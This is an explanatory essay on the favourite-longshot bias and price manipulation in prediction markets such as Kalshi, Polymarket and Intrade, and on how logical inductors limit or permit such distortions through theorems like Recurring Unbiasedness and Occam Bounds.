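| Subject | Return if every market counts equally | Return if every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
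| All markets | −6% | −19% |
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |

A third method counts every event equally, where an event is Polymarket's grouping of related markets, such as those on different candidates in one election. This reverses the overall result, with longshots gaining 4 per cent, because events with many markets tended to have the worst longshots.

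A few large wins also make such averages unreliable. Someone who bought a share in Donald Trump's 2024 victory at 8 cents made a profit of 1,150 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 19 per cent loss runs from a loss of 47 per cent to a gain of 8 per cent, and the interval for sports is far wider. The evidence for a bias is strongest in politics and crypto, where longshots clearly lost money by both methods in the table.

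Whether longshots look overpriced or underpriced can even depend on the measure. When every market counts equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that longshots paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, although the average return was negative. This is possible because the same loss in cents is a larger percentage of a lower price. Suppose one share costs 1 cent and never pays, while another costs 9 cents and pays a dollar 10.5 per cent of the time. On average the two prices are a quarter of a cent too low, but the average return is −42 per cent, because the first share returns −100 per cent and the second +17 per cent.

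### Love of risk or misjudged chances

People might overpay for longshots because they enjoy risk. They would know the true chances and accept a poor average return for the possibility of a big win. Or they might care only about average winnings but think that small chances are larger than they are. Snowberg and Wolfers write these explanations as two equations. Let p be a horse's chance of winning and O its odds, so that a winning $1 bet earns a profit of O dollars. For the risk lover,

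p × U(O) = 1,

where U(O) is the value the bettor puts on winning O dollars, on a scale where a lost bet has value 0 and not betting has value 1. For the bettor who misjudges chances,

π(p) × (O + 1) = 1,

where π(p) is the chance the bettor perceives. Bets on single horses can't separate these explanations, because one can choose either U or π to fit the odds perfectly. One curve for π that fits well turns a true chance of 1 per cent into about 1.6 per cent, and one of 90 per cent into about 88.

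Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at combined bets. In an exacta, the bettor must name the first two horses in the right order. Suppose horse A has odds of 4 to 1 and horse B has odds of 9 to 1. A bettor who misjudges chances thinks A has a 1/5 chance of winning and B has a 1/10 chance. If A wins, B's perceived chance of beating the rest is 0.1/(1 − 0.2), or 1/8. The bettor multiplies 1/5 by 1/8 to get 1/40, so the exacta with A first should have odds of 39 to 1. The same calculation gives 44 to 1 with B first. In the data, the average odds on such exactas were also 39 to 1 and 44 to 1.

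A risk lover would accept shorter odds on both exactas, since they are as risky as bets on single horses with the same small chance of winning, which had much worse returns than bets at 4 or 9 to 1. The prediction based on misjudged chances was closer to the actual price for 57.9 per cent of the 197,551 exactas in the data, and for 71.1 per cent of bets on the first three horses in order. This evidence favours the explanation that bettors misjudge each step separately. The test can't distinguish a risk lover from someone who misjudges the chance of the whole combination directly, because both would price an exacta like any other bet with the same chance of winning.

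Bürgi and colleagues also had to assume that traders misjudge probabilities to explain Kalshi's prices. In their model, traders disagree, and their average belief lies 9 per cent of the way from the true probability to 50 per cent. For an event with a 1 per cent chance, the average belief is 5.4 per cent. Traders with moderate beliefs post offers and wait, while those with more extreme beliefs accept the offers and pay more. If the average belief were correct, traders who post offers would profit from the others' mistakes, and their percentage gains would be largest on cheap contracts. In the data, traders who posted offers also lost money on cheap contracts. Disagreement can push a price away from the average belief, as in Manski's market, but does not by itself explain these losses.

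Another explanation, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, doesn't require bettors to misjudge probabilities. If many people with independent information bet, a given share of bets on the favourite is strong evidence that it will win. But the odds in a betting pool depend only on how the money is divided, so they understate this evidence, and the gap grows as more people bet. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find some support for this on Polymarket: bets on longshots lost 29 per cent in the markets with the most previous trading, compared with 4 to 7 per cent in the rest. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that the balance between information and noise changes as news arrives, so the bias might change as settlement approaches.

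### Fees and the poor return on selling

Fees are largest relative to price on cheap contracts. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7 per cent of P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. The fee was about 0.2 cents at a price of either 3 or 97 cents, which is nearly 7 per cent of the lower price and 0.2 per cent of the higher. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that adding fees produces a form of longshot bias in a model whose prices would otherwise equal the true probabilities. But fees this small can't explain a loss of 60 per cent. People who posted offers on Kalshi paid no fee and still lost money on cheap contracts. Longshots also lost money on Polymarket in markets without reported fees.

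None of this explains why sellers don't correct the price. In the earlier example, a share costs 3 cents and the true frequency is 1 per cent. A seller must put up 97 cents to earn 2 cents on average, a return of about 2 per cent. If settlement is a year away, a savings account may pay more. A Kelly bettor who knew the true frequency would commit two thirds of their wealth to the sale, but their wealth would grow by only about 0.9 per cent a round, and they would lose the entire two thirds if the longshot won.

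On Kalshi, people who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more, which is the same as selling the other side at 50 cents or less, earned an average return of 2.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 33 per cent. The amounts on offer were also small. In an inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues use as an example, only $33.60 worth of "yes" contracts was available at the best price.

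If the cost of collateral sustains the bias, bets on longshots should lose less where sellers need less collateral. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this by comparing Polymarket events in which sellers can share collateral across mutually exclusive outcomes with events in which they can't. Bets on longshots lost more with shared collateral. They lost 7.8 per cent rather than 5.9 per cent when weighting every market equally, and 26 per cent rather than 10 per cent when weighting every dollar equally. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it doesn't show that collateral is irrelevant, because the two kinds of event differ in other ways.

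### What is left in a logical inductor

LIA charges no fees and has no interest rate, but its traders include programs that buy every sentence priced below 5 cents, whatever the evidence, as a risk lover or a bettor who misjudges small chances might. It also limits sellers much as an exchange does, because selling an unsettled sentence at 3 cents takes 97 cents of the seller's budget. With a budget of $1, a trader can buy 33 such shares but sell only one. If every trader staked its whole budget, 3 per cent of the money would be enough to hold the price at 3 cents, even if all the rest were bet against the sentence.

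However, these buyers can't replace their losses. LIA's traders can never lose more than $2 in total, whereas new customers bring new money to Kalshi every year. If 1 per cent of the sentences in a series are true, a Kelly seller with a $1 budget is tenth on the list, and each bet settles before the next, then the limit on gains derived earlier lets the price stay at 3 cents for only about 950 rounds.

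For logical inductors in general, two theorems rule out a lasting bias. Both concern a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a computer can write down efficiently and that the axioms eventually prove or refute. Recurring Calibration (Theorem 4.3.3) compares prices in some range, say from 2 to 4 cents, with the frequency of truth. Give sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ of 0 if its price on day i is outside the range and 1 if it is well inside, with a gradual change near the edges. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. If the weights add up to infinity, then the weighted frequency

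(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

either converges to a number in the range or keeps returning arbitrarily close to one.

Calibration alone is a weak test, since a reasoner can pass it while giving the same price to sentences it should price differently. Suppose that out of every 100 sentences, 94 are obviously false and the other six are as unpredictable as coin tosses. If the reasoner prices every sentence at 3 cents, about 3 per cent turn out true and its calibration is perfect.

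Recurring Unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6) rules this out. Any efficient program can set the weights, under the same conditions as in the earlier theorem about feedback. The weighted average of price − truth must then keep returning arbitrarily close to zero, so if it converges, its limit is zero. In the example, one could give weight only to the six unpredictable sentences, whose prices would be 47 cents too low on average.

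### How a longshot seller exploits the bias

Garrabrant and colleagues prove these results with a trader that buys underpriced sentences. The reverse strategy is to sell overpriced longshots. Suppose that the prices in some series stay near 3 cents and that, from some day on, the average of price − truth over the series so far is always above 2 cents. True sentences might come in clumps, so a few large sales could ruin the seller.

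It therefore sells only 0.01/(k + 1) of a share in each sentence, where k is the day it starts, until it has sold one share in total. A seller that starts on day 99 sells a ten-thousandth of a share in each of 10,000 sentences. It takes in about 3 cents and expects to pay out about 1. Once all the sentences have settled, it is certain to have gained at least 1 cent, whatever order the true ones come in, because sales of this size over the whole series so far would have gained more than 2 cents, and the 98 sentences it missed can account for less than 1 cent of that.

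The seller can never be down by more than a dollar, because it has sold only one share in total, spread over 10,000 sentences. When all of them have settled, it starts again with smaller sales in later sentences and gains at least another cent. If the bias lasted, these gains would grow without limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor. On a real exchange, a return of a few cents per dollar of collateral might not be worth the wait, but the logical induction criterion does not depend on how long the gains take.

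### Where the theorems stop

Both theorems concern infinite series and allow any bias over a finite stretch. They also rule out only biases that an efficient rule can find. A set of longshots might be badly overpriced as a group, but if no efficient program can pick out the set, no trader on the list can sell it.

When the share of sentences that are true never converges, correct prices can look biased for very long periods. In the earlier series of clusters, each ten times as large as the one before, suppose that all the sentences in a cluster now make the same claim, that two particular far-out digits of π are both 0. The correct price is then 1 cent, and about one cluster in 100 is true. When a true cluster ends, about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far are true. If the next cluster is false, the share falls to about 9 per cent, and another false cluster brings it to about 0.9 per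 cent.

About 98 of every 100 clusters therefore end with fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences true. Someone who checked the record at the end of any of those 98 would conclude that longshots were overpriced, but at the end of either of the other two would conclude that their prices were far too low. Recurring Unbiasedness allows this because the average error still keeps returning to zero. Polymarket's averages have a milder form of this problem, since a single result in a heavily traded market can change them greatly.

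### A price floor

Some traders in a logical inductor push prices the other way. One is the trader described earlier, which buys another share of an undecidable sentence each time the price halves. It behaves much like a bettor who favors longshots, since it has no evidence that the sentence is true. Such trading leads to the Non-Dogmatism theorem (4.6.2), under which a sentence that the axioms do not refute has a limiting price above $0, and one that they do not prove has a limiting price below $1.

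Garrabrant and colleagues' Occam Bounds (Theorem 4.6.4) specify how far above 0. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence φ. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that every sentence the axioms do not refute has a limiting price of at least

C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Simpler sentences therefore have higher price floors. Applying the same bound to negations shows that the limiting price of every unproved sentence is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)) below $1.

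The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ when its price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on that sentence. Nobody can compute κ exactly, so the trader uses an estimate that improves as it finds shorter programs. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−κ(φ)) for all sentences add up to at most 1, and each trader spends at most $1 in total.

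If no constant C worked, then for every k the price of some unrefuted sentence would fall so low that trader k bought all k + 1 shares of it. In a plausible world where the sentence is true, trader k would be at least k dollars ahead. A single trader could then combine half of trader 2's orders, a quarter of trader 8's, an eighth of trader 24's, and so on, with a fraction 2^(−j) of the orders of trader j × 2^j. This trader would risk at most $1 but have no limit on its possible gains, so it would exploit the market.

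This proof guarantees only an extremely low floor. If the combined trader were tenth on LIA's list, the limit on its gains would imply a C of about 2^(−6160), although the actual prices might be much higher.

### Is the floor a longshot bias?

The floor would be a longshot bias if it kept the prices of sentences above the rate at which they turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss whether it does, but the answer follows from their theorems for sentences that the axioms eventually prove or disprove.

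A sentence that the axioms refute has no floor, since its limiting price is 0. But before the refutation, a trader may be unable to tell it from a sentence that nobody will ever refute. The traders in the proof of Occam Bounds buy both kinds, so they can hold up the price of a refutable sentence for a while. Each trader spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on a sentence φ, however, and these amounts add up to at most 1 over all sentences. So even if C were 1, no more than 33 sentences could have a floor of 3 cents, and the floor can't support an endless series of refutable longshots at that price. In fact, the earlier result about patterns implies that prices approach 0 in any series of refutable sentences that a computer can efficiently write down.

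The limiting prices of an infinite series of sentences share a floor above zero if a program can list the sentences and they could all be true together (Uniform Non-Dogmatism, theorem 4.6.3). For example, suppose the axioms are those of pure logic, and the n-th sentence asserts the first n axioms of standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, the prices of these sentences have such a floor. But consistency also means that the axioms never refute any of the sentences, so there are no false longshots for a seller to profit from.

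If the axioms never decide a sentence, its contract never settles, so there is no payment frequency to compare its price with. A price of 3 cents for such a sentence therefore can't be too high in the way Kalshi's prices were. It does have to be consistent with the prices of related sentences, and the floors allow this.

Someone who thinks that every statement about whole numbers is true or false, even if nobody can prove which, may disagree. Nearly all mathematicians believe that the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is false. If they are right, Peano arithmetic can't refute the sentence, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic keeps the sentence's price above 0 forever. Judged by its truth, the sentence is permanently overpriced, but a seller could never safely collect the profit, because the seller would always owe a dollar in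 some plausible world.

The same difficulty affects any series that mixes sentences of both kinds. Consider claims that particular computer programs eventually stop. If a program stops, Peano arithmetic proves it, but if it runs forever, there may be no proof of that. Suppose 1 per cent of the programs stop, the axioms can't rule out that all the others stop too, and a share in each claim costs 3 cents. Someone who sells one share of each gains an average of 2 cents a share, but each sale lowers their net worth in the worst plausible world by 97 cents. If they have a budget of $1 and sell a share in a program that never stops, they can never sell another, because the claim is never settled.

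Recurring Calibration and Recurring Unbiasedness do not apply here, because the axioms do not decide every sentence, and the seller used in their proofs can't exploit the price. Selling longshots has its worst return in this case, because the seller never gets the collateral back. Adding a deadline to the claims removes the problem. Every claim that the n-th program stops within 2^n steps is decidable, so if 1 per cent of those claims are true, their prices can't stay at 3 cents.

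## Manipulation by a wealthy trader

People who overpay for longshots lose money by mistake. A manipulator accepts losses in order to move a price that other people will read. A supporter of a trailing candidate, for example, might buy shares in that candidate so that donors and voters think the race is still close. (Traders can also try to change the event that settles a bet, which is the subject of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).)

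Economists disagree about how much harm manipulation does. Robin Hanson, who designed the market maker described earlier, has argued for two decades that manipulators tend to make prices more accurate. Critics reply that this happens only if other traders notice the false price and have enough money to correct it.

### Losses that pay for better information

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) starts from Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading. In its simplest version, one informed trader knows what a share is worth. Noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information, place random orders. Market makers see only the total of all orders and raise the price by an amount λ for every share in that total.

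Suppose the informed trader knows that a share is worth d more than the public estimate. An order for x shares raises the price by λx, so the expected profit is

x × (d − λx),

which is greatest when x = d/(2λ). Let σ be the typical size of d and s the typical size of the noise traders' total order (both are standard deviations). Competing market makers break even on average, and this requires λ = σ/(2s). The informed trader's average profit is then

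σ × s / 2.

The informed trader's profit is proportional to the amount of noise, because it comes from noise traders' losses. More noise does not make the price less accurate, because the informed trader places larger orders when there is more noise to hide them, so the price always removes half the variance in the share's worth.

Suppose σ is 10 cents, s is 100 shares, and finding out what the share is worth costs $8. The research would earn only $5 on average, so nobody does it, and the price is typically wrong by 10 cents. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise s to 200 shares, the research earns $10 on average, so somebody does it, and the typical error falls to about 7 cents.

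Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who loses more the further the actual price is from a target that the other traders don't know. In their model, the average target has no effect on prices, but greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate by making information more profitable.

Hanson says in his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* that people who find this impossible are confusing two effects. If everyone else's orders are fixed, a manipulator who buys more does raise the price. But the others expect some manipulation and allow for it. In the example with 200 shares of noise, each share moves the price by 0.025 cents. If market makers expect a manipulator to buy 300 shares on average, they ignore the first 300, so a manipulator who buys 300 doesn't move the price. One who buys 500 raises it by 5 cents, and one who unexpectedly buys nothing leaves it 7.5 cents too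 low.

The argument therefore depends on traders who know that somebody may be manipulating the price, can find out the truth at a reasonable cost, and have enough money to act on it. It is also about average accuracy, so a particular price can still be badly wrong on the day somebody relies on it.

### Experiments

Laboratory experiments disagree on whether manipulators make prices less accurate. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an extra reward for raising the price. These traders made higher offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as without manipulators. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulators who had plenty of money and no aim except manipulation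 could destroy the information in prices and mislead people who relied on them. Porter worked on both experiments, so the results probably differ more because of the manipulators' money and incentives than because of the laboratory.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They then compared average prices in the raised and lowered markets.

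| Time since the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Part of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, although the trades contained no information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had concluded in 2004 that manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond a short transition.

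Other traders undid more of the change in markets with more traders. After a week they had undone 33 per cent of it in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17 per cent in the rest. They had undone 47 per cent on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23 per cent on other questions. Only about 9 per cent of the markets were on both sites, so this second difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because someone who can look up an independent forecast has less reason to trust a price that has just moved.

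Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market with 11 cautious traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1. After a purchase moved the price from 50 to 55 cents, the traders undid only about 40 per cent of the increase, however long they had. Each was willing to bet a little more against the higher price, but not enough to cancel the purchase completely. If the traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they undid none of the increase.

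These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move, worth about $2 in donations to charity. In a follow-up on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank faster than in the first experiment but remained on each of the six days with complete data.

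It is hard to say what would happen in a market worth millions. More people would be watching, which should speed up the correction. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a correction would also cost more, and that traders are more likely to think an expensive trade was made by someone with information. They also suspect that much larger price changes would not last as long as the ones they made, because traders would not believe a price that jumped to an implausible level.

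A manipulator can do damage without moving the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, managers used market prices to help them choose policies. When they suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market.

### The Romney bettor of 2012

For *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained the record of every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election. The record covered about 6,300 accounts, which Intrade identified only by number. One account bet on Mitt Romney, or against Barack Obama, throughout the campaign and lost almost $6.9 million. In the final two weeks, a third of all the money bet on Romney came from this account.

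This trader's pattern of orders was more suspicious than the size of the bets. At about 3:30 on the afternoon of Election Day, there were standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 per cent of their $10 face value, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 per cent. While these offers remained, Romney's price could not fall below about 28 per cent and Obama's could not rise above about 71. Someone who only wanted to bet on Romney would have had good reason to withdraw such offers as results came in, because better-informed traders could otherwise accept them.

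The barrier held for hours. Obama's price rose with the early results on Betfair, a larger exchange, but hardly moved on Intrade. Between 7:30 and 9 p.m. the trader spent more than $375,000 holding Intrade's price in place. When the trader stopped, it quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi consider innocent explanations. Someone who thought Romney was underpriced could have bought the same bet for less on Betfair, although Americans would have found that difficult. Someone with investments that would suffer from a Romney victory might have been buying insurance. But stock prices rose slightly, if anything, when Obama's chances improved that year, so a bet on Romney would have been poor insurance for a position in the overall stock market. Rothschild and Sethi think it more likely that the trader wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout, but they can't prove it.

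The case supports part of Hanson's argument, since the trader's losses went to people who bet the other way. Two of the largest Obama bettors made about $867,000 and $319,000. But the prospect of such profits did not attract enough money in time. At 7:30 p.m., buying the nearest Obama contracts on offer would have taken over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. For months before that, Obama contracts had cost 5 to 10 points less on Intrade than on Betfair, but profiting from the gap required keeping collateral on both exchanges and converting dollars to pounds.

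The trader may not have fooled anyone. Observers could compare the two exchanges, and some posted pictures of the strange orders on social media that afternoon. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader achieved any wider aim.

### The Polymarket bettor of 2024

In October 2024, four accounts on Polymarket placed more than $45 million in bets on Donald Trump. After investigating, Polymarket said the accounts belonged to one French trader with a background in financial services (Bloomberg Law, *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader*, 2024). On 17 October, a share in Trump's victory cost 62 cents (*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the bets were distorting the odds. The trader, who used the name Théo, told the newspaper that the only aim was to make money and denied any political agenda (Fortune, 2024).

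Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation, but it had an interest in that conclusion. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) also quotes analysts at the data company Kaiko, who thought the market lacked liquidity after another bettor's large order moved the price sharply.

Théo won almost $50 million. CoinJournal's *Polymarket under scrutiny in France after trader made $50M on Trump's win* says the bets relied on private "neighbour" polls, which ask people how they think their neighbours will vote. If so, Théo was an informed trader, and the price rose because it came to reflect new information. Trump's victory is only weak evidence that Théo was informed, because a trader who gave Trump a 90 per cent chance would have considered the win only about one and a half times as likely as the price of 62 cents implied.

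The trader's nationality, the four accounts and the approximate sums are well established. Nobody has shown how much these bets raised the price, or whether the price was too high. If Trump had lost, the same trades would have looked much like those of the Romney bettor.

### What it costs to hold a price

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates how much trading usually goes with a given change in price. In markets with a detectable effect, the median for a change of 5 percentage points was $21,773. The most prominent fifth of markets took about 11 times as much money to move as the least prominent fifth, but journalists were also about 12 times as likely to quote the odds in those markets after a large move. Dividing the cost of a move by the chance of a quotation gives an expected cost of $0.7 million to $1 million per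 quotation in every fifth, which would be cheap for a national campaign. The real cost is lower, since a manipulator can resell the shares.

The earlier market with two traders shows what determines the loss. At price p, trader A orders 0.8 − p shares and trader B orders 0.3 − p, so the price is 55 cents. Suppose that 55 per cent of the sentences in the series are true, so this price is correct, and that each bet settles before the next. A manipulator wants to hold the price at 75 cents.

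At 75 cents, A buys 0.05 shares and B sells 0.45, so the manipulator must buy the other 0.4. Each share costs 20 cents more than it is worth, so the manipulator loses an average of 0.4 × 20, or 8 cents, a round. A budget of $1 lasts about 12 rounds. B gains an average of 9 cents a round, 8 from the manipulator and 1 from A.

In general, holding the price at a distance d from 55 cents takes 2d shares a round and loses 2d² dollars on average.

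| Price to hold | Shares bought each round | Money at risk each round | Average loss each round | Rounds that $1 lasts on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 0.1 | 6 cents | 0.5 cents | 200 |
| 65 cents | 0.2 | 13 cents | 2 cents | 50 |
| 75 cents | 0.4 | 30 cents | 8 cents | 12 |
| 95 cents | 0.8 | 76 cents | 32 cents | 3 |

Small distortions are very cheap, because the manipulator buys few shares and overpays only slightly for each. A distortion four times as large costs sixteen times as much.

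Manipulation costs more when an informed rival trades against it. Suppose a third trader knows that the right price is 55 cents and trades ten times as heavily as A or B, ordering 10 × (0.55 − p) shares. To hold the price at 75 cents, the manipulator must now buy 2.4 shares and lose 48 cents a round, so the dollar lasts about two rounds. If there is no third trader, and A and B defer to the market by each moving their beliefs halfway to its price, their orders are half as large and the dollar lasts 25 rounds.

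Slow settlement limits how long the manipulator can hold the price at 75, which takes 30 cents a round. If no bets settle, the manipulator's dollar lasts only three rounds. But A and B have their money tied up too, so whether the manipulation lasts depends on who runs out first.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, derive a simple formula for a market in which everyone's orders are proportional to their budget. If a biased trader has a fraction ρ of all the money and values a share at Δ more than it is worth, the price is wrong by

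ρ × Δ.

In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the other bettors are right on average, a trader who holds 40 per cent of the money and overvalues a share by 10 cents would raise its price by 4 cents. In simulations with 100 other bettors, a biased trader needed about that much of the money to make a meaningful difference. When the other bettors relied entirely on the market price for their own beliefs, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

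According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the top 1 per cent of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2 per cent of financial participation. But that is more than 30,000 accounts, and their owners don't all want the same price. One person is much more likely to have 40 per cent of the money in a small market.

### Manipulators in a logical inductor

LIA's list contains every efficient trading program, including manipulators. One of them orders 0.4 shares of each sentence in some series, whatever the price. In the market with two traders, that is enough to hold the price at 75 cents. The effect such traders can have follows from the theorems and the details of LIA, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss these traders as manipulators.

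Suppose the manipulator kept prices 20 cents too high forever on a series of sentences that all eventually settle. Another program on the list could then exploit the market in the same way as the seller of longshots, so a logical inductor can't have such prices. Either the manipulator must eventually run out of money, or its rivals must become rich enough to overwhelm it.

A manipulator might try to finance itself by trading honestly on most days and spending the profits on manipulation. Suppose an efficient program can tell which of its trades are honest, and those trades never put more than a fixed sum at risk. Then the honest trades alone make up another efficiently computable trader. That trader can't exploit the market, so its winnings have an upper limit, and so does the total the manipulator can spend.

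A limited amount of money can still pay for infinitely many distortions if they shrink. In the market with two traders, raising the price by 20 cents in the first round, 10 in the second, 6.7 in the third and 20/n in the n-th costs an average total of about 13 cents over all rounds. The logical induction criterion allows this because the distortions approach zero.

Rival traders in LIA also respond unusually quickly. MarketMaker has all the orders before it sets any price, so a rival who would sell at 75 cents does so on the same day that the manipulator pushes the price there. Rivals on Intrade faced two obstacles that LIA removes: they had to notice the change and transfer money to the exchange.

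Hanson and Oprea's reason for optimism only partly applies to LIA. Its traders are fixed programs, so a manipulator's losses can't lead them to do more research. But the programs that bet against the manipulator gain what it loses, which gives them more influence on later prices.

How far a manipulator can move a price depends on its place in the list. Suppose A and B each have 512 times the manipulator's weight, which is the advantage of first place over tenth. With a budget of $1, the manipulator can buy about 1.8 shares at 55 cents. Weighting reduces this order to 0.0035 shares, which raises the price by less than a fifth of a cent. But a manipulator in first place, with A and B in tenth and eleventh, could hold the price at almost any level until its budget ran out.

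A wealthy trader could still distort prices on finitely many days, because the criterion allows any prices on those days. If the axioms never decide a sentence, the trader could even affect its price permanently, within the limits that coherence and the price floors set.

### An honest record and one day that matters

A trader could earn its wealth by forecasting well and then spend it all on the one day when somebody will act on the price. The limit on total spending doesn't prevent this, because the trader may only need to move the price on that day.

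Take a market of Kelly bettors in which 30 per cent of the sentences are true. Alice's trader always gives them a probability of 80 per cent. A newcomer gives them the correct 30 per cent and starts with a thousandth of the money. Like Bob's trader earlier, it gains on Alice's by a factor of about 1.8 a round, so after about 16 rounds it has 90 per cent of the money. The price is then

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35,

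or 35 cents, which is close to the truth. In the next round the newcomer bets as though it were certain that the sentence is true. The price becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98,

or 98 cents, although the sentence still has only a 30 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, the newcomer loses everything to Alice's trader, but by then somebody may have acted on the price.

Moving money to good forecasters normally makes prices more accurate, but it also gives the newcomer the power to distort them. A trader who has been honest for sixteen rounds could be honest or dishonest in the seventeenth, so a rule that assigns influence by past performance alone can't tell the two kinds of trader apart in time.

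LIA has a partial defence that real markets lack. If its list includes a program that forecasts well for 16 rounds and then lies, it also includes a program that forecasts in the same way and never lies. Both earn the same returns until the day of the lie, so the ratio of their wealth stays what it was at the start. If they started equal and have 45 per cent of the money each, the price on that day is

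0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.665.

This is still a large error. But if the honest program comes nine places before the dishonest one, it has 512 times as much money, and the lie moves the price by little more than a tenth of a cent.

A list that orders programs by length will often put the honest program first, since the dishonest one needs extra instructions for when to lie. If each program gets half the weight of the one before it, even a slightly longer program could have too little wealth to matter. This order is not guaranteed, because a quirk of the programming language might make a dishonest program shorter than its honest counterpart. The logical induction criterion does not require such weights, so a logical inductor built in another way might lack this defence.

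A program that distorts prices repeatedly, on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, is easier to counter. Another efficient program can calculate the same days and bet against it on each of them. If the answers arrive in time, the theorem about feedback applies to these days, so the average error on them must approach zero. However, the theorem doesn't limit how many times the first program can succeed before the average error becomes small.

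### Traders with unlimited money

All these limits depend on finite budgets. In 2025 Abram Demski, a researcher who works on logical induction, proposed thinking of the deductive process as a trader with infinite wealth. It settles bets by trading instead of judging them from outside the market. When it proves a sentence, it offers to buy any number of shares at $1, so nobody will sell for less. When it refutes a sentence, it sells any number of shares at any price above zero, and the price falls to zero.

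A trader like this completely controls the price of every sentence it has decided. Demski argues that its money doesn't flood the market and distort the other prices, because the deductive process never reverses a decision.

Suppose Alice buys a share at 60 cents and Bob sells one short at the same price. When a proof appears, Alice sells her share to the deductive process for $1. Bob has to buy a share back for $1 to close his position, and the process can sell him Alice's. Alice gains 40 cents and Bob loses 40. The deductive process has bought and sold one share at the same price, so it has put no money into the market.

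Now suppose that an infinitely wealthy trader fixed the price at $1 on Monday, at zero on Tuesday, at $1 again on Wednesday, and so on. Anyone could buy as many shares as they liked for almost nothing on Tuesday and sell them for $1 on Wednesday. Whoever did this first would have enough money to set the price of every other sentence, even if they knew nothing about those sentences.

The proposal is meant to let evidence be a matter of degree. A proof forces a price to $1, but a weaker judge could hold it above some lower level, or push it with only a limited amount of money. Demski's example is a trader that keeps a sentence's price at 5 cents or more, perhaps because the sentence is simple, by buying any number of shares below that price. The traders behind Occam Bounds do something similar with limited budgets. Demski thinks a trader that enforces such a floor could safely have infinite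 wealth, as long as the deductive process doesn't.

The two traders would conflict as soon as the deductive process refuted the sentence. One would sell shares at, say, 1 cent while the other would still buy them at 4. Anyone could buy from the first, sell to the second and gain 3 cents a share on any number of shares. LIA avoids this conflict because the traders behind Occam Bounds can spend only a limited amount.

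A safe trader with infinite wealth must therefore be impossible to exploit in some sense, but Demski leaves that sense undefined. The definition in *Logical Induction* is too strict. Suppose an infinitely wealthy trader holds the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. By that definition, a rival who buys a share every day exploits the price, as in the earlier example. But if nobody in the market will ever pay more than 50 cents, the rival can only sell the shares for what they cost, so nobody profits from the wrong price. If the deductive process is also an infinitely wealthy trader, however, the rival can buy at 50 cents and sell at $1.

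One possible rule is that an infinitely wealthy trader must never pay more for a share than the lowest price at which it ever sells one. Demski doesn't propose this rule, but it fits the examples. It allows the deductive process, the floor of 5 cents and the fixed price of 50 cents, and excludes the trader that changes its mind every day.

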